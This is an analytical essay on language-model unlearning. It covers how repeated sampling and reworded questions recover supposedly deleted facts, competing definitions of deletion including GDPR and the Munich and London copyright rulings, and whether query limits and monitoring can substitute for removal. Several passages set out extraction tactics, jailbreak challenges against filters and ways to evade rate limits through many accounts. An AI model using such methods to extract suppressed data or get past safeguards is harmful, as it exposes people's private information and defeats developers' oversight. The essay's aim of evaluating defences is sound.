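1. Unlearn the forget set with an existing method, such as gradient difference.
2. Draw 20 answers to every forget-set question and 5 to every retain-set question.
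3. Add the forget-set answers that reveal the fact to the forget set, and the correct retain-set answers to the retain set.
4. Unlearn again on the enlarged sets, then repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds.

The process takes about two hours. It cut leak@128 to 0.041, and the score on retained authors went up slightly, perhaps because the model had also trained on its own correct answers about them. PMC, which trains a model on its own harmless answers, reduced leak@128 to 0.149, but the model lost much more of what it was supposed to keep.

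However, RULE trains on the same 400 questions that the test asks, and identifies leaks with the same scorer that later marks the results. The 0.041 result shows that a developer can suppress almost every right answer to a known list of questions. A user who words the questions differently might recover more of those answers.

The news articles are a fairer test of this, because GPT-4o wrote new training questions from them and Reisizadeh and colleagues checked by hand that none overlapped with the test. Starting from the BLUR-NPO model, RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68. Leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15, and the score on retained articles fell from 0.24 to 0.20, so some of the improvement may be general damage. The scoring and the model also differ from TOFU's, but much of RULE's success on TOFU probably depended on having the questions available in advance. Reisizadeh and colleagues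 call RULE "an initial step" in their ICML 2026 abstract, which seems about right.

On TOFU, a model that had only lost the facts should guess right about as often as the retrained model, which does so on 62% of questions. The model trained with RULE guesses right on 4%, which suggests that it has learned to avoid the right answers. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, a user who knows how the developer trained it can work out that the missing answer is the true one.

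### Gibberish on hazardous knowledge

A model can also have a low leak rate because it is broken. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. The version unlearned with NPO scored 26% on multiple choice however many attempts it had, and when it had to write out its answers, a judge found no leaks.

The written answers explain the perfect result. When asked in which country a certain mould contaminates most peanuts, the NPO model produced strings of slashes and asterisks, then an instruction to write a product description for a kitchen appliance. When the experimenters added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing, the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model.

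Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting, but they also write that it shows NPO effectively removes the knowledge. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that writes gibberish whenever biology comes up will pass any test based only on its answers, whatever its weights encode. The sampling test doesn't rule out that a little retraining could recover the knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues found with RMU.

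RMU itself leaked more as the number of attempts grew, at least when temperature and top-p were both 1. The multiple-choice results are weak evidence of this, since random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 16 attempts. The written answers are better evidence. The judge again found more leaks in them with more attempts, and almost none when both settings were 0.2.

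Harry Potter and WMDP are the only tests here of knowledge from pretraining, and neither has a retrained model for estimating how much of the score comes from guessing. TOFU has one, but its facts are invented and the models learned them shortly before unlearning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than facts learned earlier, so leak rates for facts about real people could be higher. All the models are small, with one to seven billion weights, so the same percentages may not hold for a large commercial model.

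### Changing the question

Asking a model the same question 128 times is a crude way to extract information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, then applied four methods meant to make it forget two authors (40 questions). All four methods easily passed TOFU's main statistical test, with p-values between 0.765 and 0.999. A second language model, which had not been trained on TOFU, then rewrote each question in eight styles and revised its attempts when they failed.

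| Model | Share of attempts counted as recovering the fact |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% |
| RMU | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% |
| NPO | 72.8% |

On these figures, unlearning hardly protected the two authors. Recovery also varied with the style of the question. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, between 45% and 70%, and RMU failed most often, at 95%, when the question was rewritten as a text for the model to complete.

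The figures are probably too high, because the recovery test didn't include a retrained model and some of the facts are easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues use the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as their example to show that SimNPO had not really forgotten, but a model could guess the answer, Kuwait City, from the author's name.

The judge also made mistakes. One person checked ten of its decisions and disagreed with three. Of the seven answers the judge had counted as leaks, two were wrong. One gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this answer 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the 0.2 needed to count as a leak. It also missed a correct answer, which it scored 0.190. Ten answers that the experimenters picked for variety can't establish an error rate, but three disagreements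 cast doubt on the totals.

Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly (0.924) with a measure of overlap in wording. That isn't reassuring, because such a measure would make the same mistake with the sentence about the architect and the journalist, which shares most of its structure with the correct one. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.414 on the same 40 questions for a smaller retrained model that had never seen the two authors. A judge that largely tracks wording might count quite a few of that model's answers as leaks.

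It is also unclear how much the rewording helped. One of the eight styles does little more than ask the question directly, and it recovered between 77.5% and 82.5%, about as much as the more elaborate styles. Gupta and colleagues don't report how the plain English questions would have scored with the same judge, but those questions might have done nearly as well.

However, some of the recovered answers are hard to explain as luck. A model unlearned with AltPO reproduced, almost word for word, the training data's statement that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. A model unlearned with NPO reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Whatever the true recovery rate, these facts were still in the weights.

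Translating the questions seemed to recover much less. In seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. But this test scored answers by overlap in wording instead of using the judge, and the experimenters did not revise translated questions that failed. German had the highest rate, 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. If the experimenters compared the answers with English references, a correct answer in Arabic script would have scored close to zero, so the low rates may be due more to the measure than to the models.

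Gupta and colleagues do not test conversations in which each question builds on the previous answers, or attempts to reach a forgotten fact through related facts that the model still gives out. If a model reveals that a woman lives in Cornwall, a user can then ask which Cornish city she lives in, and Cornwall's only city is Truro. A low leak@128 for the original question gives no protection against this. Testing such conversations would require a retrained model for comparison even more than the other tests do, because each question adds context. Once the user has established that she lives in a Cornish city, a model trained without any information about her will also answer "Truro".

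## Competing definitions of a successful deletion

Researchers, developers and courts use at least five definitions of a successful deletion, and the same model can meet one but not another. For example, if a retrained model infers that the woman lives in Truro, the deletion has failed when judged by the model's answers but not when judged by its training data.

### Matching a retrained model

Most research on unlearning compares the result with a model retrained without the data to be removed, called the forget set. Deletion is exact if the unlearning method produces each possible model with the same probability as this retraining would. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the order of the training data, so retraining twice produces different weights.

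Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set, D∖F the training data without it, and U the unlearning method. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the deletion is exact. The formula comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting what published results can reveal about any one person.

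ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, an outcome with a 20% chance after retraining has at most a 22.1% chance after unlearning, plus δ. δ allows for rare complete failures. A developer who retrained properly 99% of the time and kept the old model the other 1% would satisfy the formula with ε at 0 and δ at 1%, so δ should be tiny for a home address.

The guarantee also covers anything users later do with the model. If a retrained model would have a 20% chance of naming Truro within 128 attempts, the unlearned model's chance has the same limit of 22.1% plus δ.

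There is a strong case that this definition is fair, because it puts the woman where she would have been if the developer had never used her data. It doesn't blame the developer for what a model could guess without her data. A developer who retrains can also prove exact deletion without testing the model, by using its records to show that the training files didn't contain her data.

Few language models meet this definition, however. Bogen and colleagues note that proofs of approximate unlearning rest on assumptions that real training may not satisfy, and that researchers developed nearly all these methods for simpler models such as classifiers. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks when describing retraining, because it directly targets only information observed in the training data, and latent information may still reach the model's answers. The developer must also decide what to leave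 out of the training data. For example, a developer that removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman must still decide whether to remove photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween.

*SoK* compares answers instead of weights. It defines unlearning as finding the distribution of answers closest to a retrained model's, so a developer may unlearn by adding a hidden instruction to each prompt without changing the weights. *SoK* infers from this definition that the unlearned model should reveal as little of the forgotten data as possible. That doesn't follow, because a retrained model sometimes guesses right, and a model that never does matches it less closely.

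### Nothing to recover from the weights

A second definition requires the weights to carry no information about the deleted fact. Deeb and Roger write this as I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the true answer to a question about the fact. Their test on held-out facts only approximates this condition. If it holds, someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could answer the question no better than someone without the weights.

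A testable definition of deletion has to limit the attacker's resources. It might require that an attacker with a stated amount of computation and related data recover the deleted fact from the model no more often than from a similar model that never had it.

The case for this definition is strongest for information such as a protocol for making a dangerous virus, because a deletion that meets it still holds if someone steals the weights, removes the operator's filters or trains the model further. A deletion judged by the model's answers is reliable only while the operator controls the model.

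Surveys disagree about when information must be removed rather than suppressed. *SoK* suggests that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, however, considers removal the only meaningful defence against harmful knowledge. The second view is more convincing for any model whose weights may leak, because suppression is easy to undo once someone has the weights.

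The strict version can also require deleting too much. To delete the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, a developer must also delete the fact that it celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1998, because the weights would otherwise still contain enough to work out the founding date.

### Never in the output

Information usually does harm when someone receives it, so one could say a deletion succeeds if the service never outputs the information, whatever the prompt and decoding settings. This definition is probably closest to what the woman wants. She wants to keep her former partner from learning where she lives, and has no reason to care whether the model's weights still encode her address.

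If this definition is taken literally, no ordinary language model meets it when sampling from its whole vocabulary. The calculation that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every text has some chance of appearing. A model that picked ten digits at random would produce any given ten-digit phone number about once in ten billion tries. Only a filter, or a decoding rule such as top-p that discards unlikely tokens, can reduce the chance to zero.

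A filter also has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter for pictures of Spiderman has probably learned from pictures of Spiderman, so the whole system still holds information that its main model may have lost. To block the woman's address, the developer would have to keep some record of it, even though the request was to erase it. The filter would also have to catch indirect answers like "Cornwall's only city".

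### A stated chance for a stated user

A developer can replace "never" with a number. It has to state what counts as a leak, who the users are and how many attempts they make. The description of the users includes their access, the decoding settings they can choose and what they already know. The deletion then succeeds if, for every user in the stated group,

chance of at least one leak in k attempts ≤ P,

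where k is the query budget and P is the highest acceptable chance. For example, the developer might claim that someone using the chat window with its normal settings has at most a 5% chance of getting the town in 128 attempts. If the user repeats one question, each answer can then leak with a probability of at most 0.04%. The claim must also cover the most successful wordings available to that group.

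This definition makes the claim specific enough to test. An auditor can try to disprove the claim without seeing the weights, and a regulator could demand a lower P for a home address than for a song lyric. Under this definition, information may be protected from a curious customer but not from a determined one.

A developer who defines success as a low chance of a leak within a set number of attempts can choose flattering values for both. A low chance in ten attempts is little evidence of safety against someone whose program makes ten thousand. A fixed limit can also count lucky guesses as leaks, so an evaluator might instead limit how far the chance exceeds that of a model retrained without the information. That works on a test such as TOFU, which comes with a retrained model, but developers rarely have one for facts learned in pretraining.

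### Data protection law

Under the fifth definition, a deletion is successful if the developer has satisfied the law. Authorities can enforce this definition, unlike the technical ones. Lawmakers can also weigh one person's wish for deletion against other people's interests.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. They can ask a company to delete their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully or relied on consent they have withdrawn. The right has exceptions, such as for some research and for data needed to comply with a legal ruling. Unlearning researchers often assume the right covers trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still debated. They think requiring a company to delete a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the article.

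How far the GDPR applies to a model depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national data protection authorities, addressed this question at the Irish authority's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters even though these are not records. Authorities must therefore examine each case.

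For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time required, the available technology, and other information a person may have. For example, the man who remembers that his former partner wanted to move back to Cornwall can recognise the right answer when a stranger couldn't.

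The EDPB requires the likelihoods to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a good average isn't enough. If a model protects 9,999 people but always gives out the ten-thousandth person's address, it fails. The test resembles a query budget combined with a requirement about the weights, but the EDPB doesn't put a number on "insignificant" or say how many queries an authority should assume.

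The EDPB accepts that an authority may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. It also says that measures applied to outputs may make leaks through queries less likely without reducing the risk of direct extraction. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. This is also the main limitation of a clean result in repeated sampling.

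Developers have a good reason to make their models anonymous. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data but then anonymized the model, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to its later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. But the developer has to produce evidence of anonymity. If an authority can't confirm that the anonymization measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

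The GDPR applies to a model that isn't anonymous. Such a model may still be lawful, but its developer needs a legal basis for using the data and must respect people's rights. The EDPB's test determines whether the GDPR applies to a model, but it doesn't settle what the developer must do after a particular request for erasure.

### Munich and London on copies inside a model

In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached different conclusions about whether a model contained copies of its training data. In the German case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that GEMA had got ChatGPT to output the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with slight changes.

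The Munich Regional Court compared answers from OpenAI's model with the original lyrics. A simple request, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", was enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the lyrics, even though the court didn't know exactly what OpenAI had trained it on. The court concluded that the model contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that users could perceive them through the interface. Under German copyright law, that made the model itself a reproduction, separate from any copy in an answer.

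OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words, so its answers vary. The Munich court was right to reject this, because memorised text can also vary under sampling. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a description in which the memorised tokens' probabilities are "often close to 100%". Even if every token in a 100-token passage had a probability of 99%, sampling would reproduce the whole passage only 37% of the time.

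The court's inference is sound for long passages but would be riskier for short ones. One of the nine songs is called "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" ("How lovely that you were born"). A model could produce that line without having seen the song, since anyone might write it on a birthday card. The case against OpenAI was stronger than one based on a single short line. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that the models had reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim.

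According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by probing the models systematically and building "lyrics expert" agents. The Munich court accepted that responsibility for an output could pass to a user who provokes it, but not to one who only enters simple prompts.

The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in both its models and its answers, so suppressing the answers would not be enough. The article in Wolters Kluwer's blog reports that ChatGPT no longer gave the lyrics when the writer tried to get them, even by asking it to translate passages of the judgment that quoted them. That is evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show whether the lyrics are still in the weights.

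In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the generated pictures after Stability agreed to block the prompts at issue. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

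Justice Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. An intangible article such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it stored a copy of the work.

The rulings differ partly because the evidence and the law differed. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts brought out long lyrics, and it asked whether the model reproduced them. The London court dealt with a different kind of model and a British rule about importing infringing copies. But the two approaches also conflict. According to Mills & Reeve, the London view allows that a model might produce pictures nearly identical to its training images without storing them. In Munich, a nearly identical answer to a simple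 prompt was the main evidence of storage.

The London reasoning would be harder to apply to a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, which can write out almost the whole of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening few words. Even if the model's weights consist only of learned patterns, a compressed file doesn't contain readable pages either, and a book can still be recovered from it. If the patterns are enough to reconstruct the novel, it is unclear what an "actual copy" would add.

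Getty's argument went further than the Munich court's. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that Getty claimed the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in Britain. On that argument, removing every recoverable photograph from the weights might not help, because Getty objected to how Stability made them. Retraining without Getty's pictures would be the clearest remedy.

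Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Justice Smith thought the meaning of "infringing copy" would clearly benefit from the Court of Appeal's attention because no British court had considered how it applied to a model. The hearing was imminent when Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* appeared in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November.

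The European Union's highest court may settle part of the German question. The Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case pending there, although they saw no need to refer their own. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. Liability for an answer would not by itself settle whether the model contains a copy.

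For now, a developer whose model has memorised a song might have to remove it from the weights in Germany but not in Britain. This is a weakness of using the law to define successful deletion, because whether the same weights meet the definition depends on the country and can change after an appeal.

### Five cases

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to the same models. The table uses a limit of 128 attempts and a maximum leak chance of 5%. In the first two cases, the developer has retrained the model without the forget set.

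| Case | Matches a retrained model | Nothing to recover from the weights | Never in the output | At most 5% in 128 attempts | The law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model names the right town by luck | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails if it guesses right once in 200 answers | Probably passes |
| The model derives the fact from retained facts | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails if it usually makes the inference | Unclear |
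| The model never gives the answer, though a retrained one would sometimes guess it | Fails | Fails if it avoids the true answer in particular | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| A hazardous fact is also in textbooks that stay in the training data | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails if the model readily states it | Data protection and copyright law don't cover the fact |
| A model still encodes a person's address but never gives it out through its service, and the developer publishes the weights | Fails before and after | Fails before and after | Passes only before | Passes only before | Probably fails the anonymity test after |

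Suppose the retrained model contains no information about the woman, but names Truro by a lucky guess once in 200 answers because the question mentions her Cornish employer. A user who asks ten times has a 4.9% chance of seeing the town, and one who asks 128 times has a 47% chance. The developer therefore passes a test that allows ten attempts and fails one that allows 128, even though it has removed everything it had about her.

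The weights pass because they would have been the same wherever she lived. The EDPB's test is whether outputs relate to people whose data the developer used in training, and she is no longer one of them. The answer "She lives in Truro" might still be personal data, since the EDPB notes that personal data can be inferred or even inaccurate. The developer may therefore have other duties when its service gives that answer.

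A retrained model might still derive a deleted fact from the remaining data, for example by inferring from Susan's home city that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This model meets the first definition, which uses a retrained model as its standard of comparison. But its weights carry information about the answer, because if Susan lived elsewhere, both the training data and the answer would be different.

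Data protection law gives no clear result here. Carlos is still in the training data as a guest at the party, and users can obtain personal data about him, so the model probably isn't anonymous. But the developer may have erased the record he asked it to erase.

A model that unlearning has taught never to name Truro passes both tests based on leaks, but it doesn't match a retrained model that would sometimes guess the town. The RULE-trained model on TOFU behaved somewhat like this. It gave the right answer within 128 attempts to 4% of questions, compared with 62% for the retrained model. If those rates were typical, approximate unlearning with a δ of zero would require an ε of at least ln(0.622/0.041), or about 2.7, which allows some events to be fifteen times as likely for one model as for the other.

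To avoid naming one town, the model must still have information about which town to avoid, and that town's absence from its answers can identify it. If the model refuses every question about the woman, it hides the town but may reveal that she asked for a deletion. If it refuses only 5% of such questions about comparable people, three refusals in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 sets of three questions.

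This could matter under the EDPB's test, because the Opinion covers inferences about whether someone's data were in the training set. The developer could fix this simply by making the model refuse all questions about private people's addresses, so that a refusal would reveal nothing about her in particular. Even then, the model would match a retrained one only if the comparison applied the same policy to both.

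Suppose a developer deletes a specialist paper on a dangerous virus, but a hazardous fact in the paper also appears in ordinary textbooks that stay in the training data. A model retrained without the paper will still learn the fact from the textbooks. The standard research definition only requires the developer's model to match that retrained model, so the developer can meet it without making the model safer. The forget set was too small for that purpose. Copyright and data protection law don't cover the fact either, since copyright protects the paper's wording and data protection law concerns information about people.

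Failure under the other technical definitions may not matter much either if anyone can read the fact in a library. None of the five definitions measures something more important, which is how much the model helps someone beyond what they could find without it. It might help a great deal by combining many harmless facts or explaining a difficult one.

A user can also paste the fact into the prompt, so a workable ban on outputs has to exempt information the user supplied. It may still need to cover any new help the model gives with using that information.

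**Published weights.** Any guarantee that relied on the operator's filters or decoding settings no longer holds once people can download the weights. Publication doesn't change the weights, so the two definitions that concern them give the same result before and after. A properly retrained model would still match the standard.

The law takes publication into account. The EDPB distinguishes a model open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods from one available only to employees. *SoK* notes that if a company has made someone's data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person has requested erasure. If the article applies to weights, a developer might have to contact people who had downloaded an older version, though it couldn't delete their copies.

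Publishing a model's weights could matter for copyright too. If Getty wins its appeal, Taylor Wessing (2026) expect the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion to be at risk, because Stability imports those weights into Britain. Stability runs the web version on servers abroad, so that version would presumably not infringe. Two users could then receive the same picture from the same weights, but only the downloaded copy of the weights would be unlawful.

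### What repeated querying changes

Repeated querying most undermines the claim that a model never outputs a piece of information, because if each answer has any fixed chance of leaking it, a leak will eventually occur.

Repeated querying can also undermine a claim that an unlearned model's answers match those of a retrained one. Suppose the retrained model names Truro in 0.1% of its answers and the unlearned one in 1.1%. This gap of one percentage point would be hard to notice in a small test. After 300 attempts, however, the retrained model has a 26% chance of having named the town at least once, and the unlearned one a 96% chance. If ε applies only to single answers, the limit for a series of answers also grows with each attempt. An ε of 0.05 for one answer becomes 6.4 after 128 independent answers, which allows one model's chance of leaking to be about 600 times the other's.

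This doesn't happen when the ε–δ formula applies to the weights. The developer produces the model once, so the limit covers every later set of questions. If δ were 1% and ε were zero, the two models' chances of naming Truro in 300 attempts could differ by at most one percentage point. A developer who claims approximate unlearning should therefore say whether its ε and δ describe the weights or a single answer.

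A claim that nobody can recover anything from the weights doesn't depend on the number of queries. Repeated querying can disprove it if the model reveals the fact far more often than a model without it would. Failing to extract the fact doesn't prove the claim, because a memorised passage may be too improbable for anyone to sample.

A query budget works as a definition of successful deletion because it specifies the number of attempts from the start. A claim that a fact can't be extracted within 128 attempts isn't refuted if someone extracts it after 10,000, but it is wrong if a user in the stated group can find a better wording that extracts it within 128.

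Under the GDPR, the effect of repeated querying depends on what people are reasonably likely to do. An authority has less reason to dismiss thousands of attempts as unrealistic when an automated agent can make them cheaply. The EDPB tells authorities to consider technological developments, so a model could stop qualifying as anonymous even if its weights don't change.

In the Munich case, if the user had needed many attempts to get an answer, OpenAI might have found it easier to argue that the user had provoked it. The number of attempts would not have changed the court's finding that the model contained a copy, and song lyrics reproduced verbatim on the five-thousandth attempt could still be evidence of a copy. Under the London court's reasoning, even a near-identical picture on the first attempt would not prove that the weights stored the original.

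## Whether limiting queries can take the place of removing information

A developer can use a query budget to describe how well a deletion holds, but it can also enforce the budget by refusing to answer users who exceed it. Hayes and colleagues suggest that if extracting a text takes more attempts than the budget allows, the developer could hold attackers to that budget "through rate limiting". The idea is attractive because removing information is so hard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the families of methods it reviews makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

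The argument for relying on limits has four premises:

1. Training a model to withhold information makes q, the chance that one answer leaks it, small.
2. The developer can limit each person to k attempts.
3. The chance of at least one leak in k attempts is at most k × q.
4. If that chance is low enough, the developer can acceptably leave the information in the weights.

The third premise is a mathematical fact. It holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as no attempt has a chance of success above q, whatever came before it. Whether the other premises hold depends on the model, the service and the information.

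### Choosing q and k together

Suppose the developer wants the man looking for his former partner to have at most a 1% chance of getting her town in 1,000 attempts. Then q, the chance that any one attempt reveals it, can be at most about 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence by sampling, the developer needs about 298,000 answers with no leaks.

| Attempts allowed | Highest q for a 1% chance of a leak | Clean answers needed |
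|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 298,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

The risk is the same in every row, so a developer who sets a strict limit can use weaker suppression and a smaller test. Cutting the limit from 1,000 attempts to 10 allows q to be a hundred times higher, and a limit is much easier to change than a model's weights.

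The last column covers only one wording of one question. For the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set, the third row would require about 119 million clean answers. Testing for an exact phone number would need no sampling, because one pass through the model gives that number's probability.

### Whether suppression makes q small enough

In the TOFU experiments described earlier, the model trained with RULE had the lowest leak rate, giving the right answer 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a developer willing to accept a 1% chance of a leak could allow ten attempts. The model trained with NPO leaked in 20.6% of answers, so even one attempt would exceed that risk.

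Lucky guesses also count towards q. The retrained model answered correctly 16.9% of the time, so a target of 1 in 100,000 is realistic only for information that a model is very unlikely to guess, such as a phone number. The target also has to hold for every wording a user might try, not only the one the developer tested.

### Accounts, people and copies of the weights

Rate limits usually restrict how many requests an account can send in a minute or a day. A limit of 1,000 a day allows 365,000 a year, and if q is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a leak over that year is 97%. The argument therefore works only if the limit covers a person's total attempts to get a particular fact. Limiting all requests to 1,000 in total would make the service useless to a programmer whose software sends that many in a day. Counting only questions about the woman would avoid this problem, but the service would have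 to recognise those questions, so the developer would need to keep a record of her.

One person can also have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI developers to train their own models on Claude's answers. The developers made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average account made roughly 670, which would have stayed within a limit of 1,000. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

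These campaigns targeted abilities such as coding, but people could also pool accounts to repeat a question. If q is 1 in 100,000, a group with 70 accounts and 1,000 attempts on each has about a 50% chance of at least one leak. With 24,000 accounts, it would get about 240 leaks. To keep the chance of any leak from those 24,000 accounts below 1%, q would have to be about 1 in 2.4 billion, and the developer would need about seven billion answers without a leak to support that figure.

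Business accounts have the opposite problem, because one account may serve thousands of people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), business customers can attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, which lets the company act against one person without cutting off the rest. The company can't do this if the customer doesn't attach identifiers.

Query limits don't restrict someone who has a copy of the weights. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But Ansari counts those fifteen as ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

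A developer that relies on query limits therefore has to keep its weights secret. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the vast majority of attackers would find the company's weights very hard to steal. That may be right, but a developer that had removed the information wouldn't have to depend on keeping its weights secret.

### How much harm one leak does

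Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what happens after a leak. If someone posts the woman's address online, anyone can find it without the model, so the developer has to consider the chance that at least one user gets the address and publishes it. That may be far higher than the chance that one particular user does. A leaked page of a novel does much less harm, and a second leak adds about as much harm as the first, so the expected number of leaks is a better guide in that case.

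Someone who wants to build a weapon may need many correct answers. Suppose a user has 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 63%, but the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a way of asking that works for one dangerous question may work for others. Developers use the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that works for most questions in a field.

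An early version of Anthropic's filters gave weak protection to a single answer but made a whole set much harder to get. In a public challenge, people tried to get past the filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

Some of the 339 may have lost interest. But the participants also had help a real attacker would lack, because a grader scored their answers. The filters Anthropic later deployed were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to get past.

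Anthropic bases its safeguards on the assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges that the safeguards protect less well when a little guidance is enough. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* adds that the measures aren't meant to stop people from getting single, commonly available facts, such as a chemical formula. OpenAI similarly worries less about one answer getting past one layer of protection, because an attacker would probably need repeated help suited to their problem.

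Anthropic also estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That might be tolerable when a project takes months, although Anthropic concedes that someone might get a useful plan in a short time. Even one such day a year would be too many if the model could reveal someone's home address.

### Treating repeated attempts as a warning

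Defenders of limits can reply that a user who keeps trying gives the developer a chance to notice. Let d be the chance that a monitor catches any one forbidden attempt, after which the developer closes the account. The chance that the user gets a leak first is about

q / (q + d).

If q is 1 in 100,000 and d is 1%, this comes to 0.1%, even with no fixed limit on attempts. A group would need about 700 accounts for a 50% chance of a leak, ten times as many as under the limit of 1,000 attempts.

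The monitor can also flag harmless requests, and the risk of a false alarm grows with use, just as the risk of a leak does. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, it will flag 63% of innocent users who send 10,000 requests at least once. A developer that closed accounts after a single flag would therefore lose many of its best customers.

OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" and uses milder responses first, such as monitoring an account more closely, filtering its answers more strictly or inviting the user to apply for vetted access. It suspends or bans accounts in more serious cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes having the model itself refuse more requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. This lowers q for the people most likely to keep trying, which a fixed limit can't do.

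There is little evidence of how well monitoring works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a safety report on a product that can browse the web and use software, describes a test in which the company ran two days of its testers' conversations through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. But these testers were experts trying hard to get dangerous biological information. A man who asks twenty times in a month where one woman lives would be much harder to spot. The report also gives no rate of false alarms for this test.

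Monitoring may also detect misuse too late. In the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic linked accounts through signs such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It detected the largest campaign while it was still running, but that campaign made over 13 million exchanges in total. Stopping someone partway through copying a model can still prevent much of the harm, but someone who wants an address may already have it by the time they are detected.

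OpenAI says its filters check all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and block individual answers. NTI's *Risky Business* understates this when it describes the company as looking for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. Ansari points out that checking individual queries, unlike monitoring training runs, directly affects users' privacy. To protect one woman's address, a service might have to examine what all its users ask.

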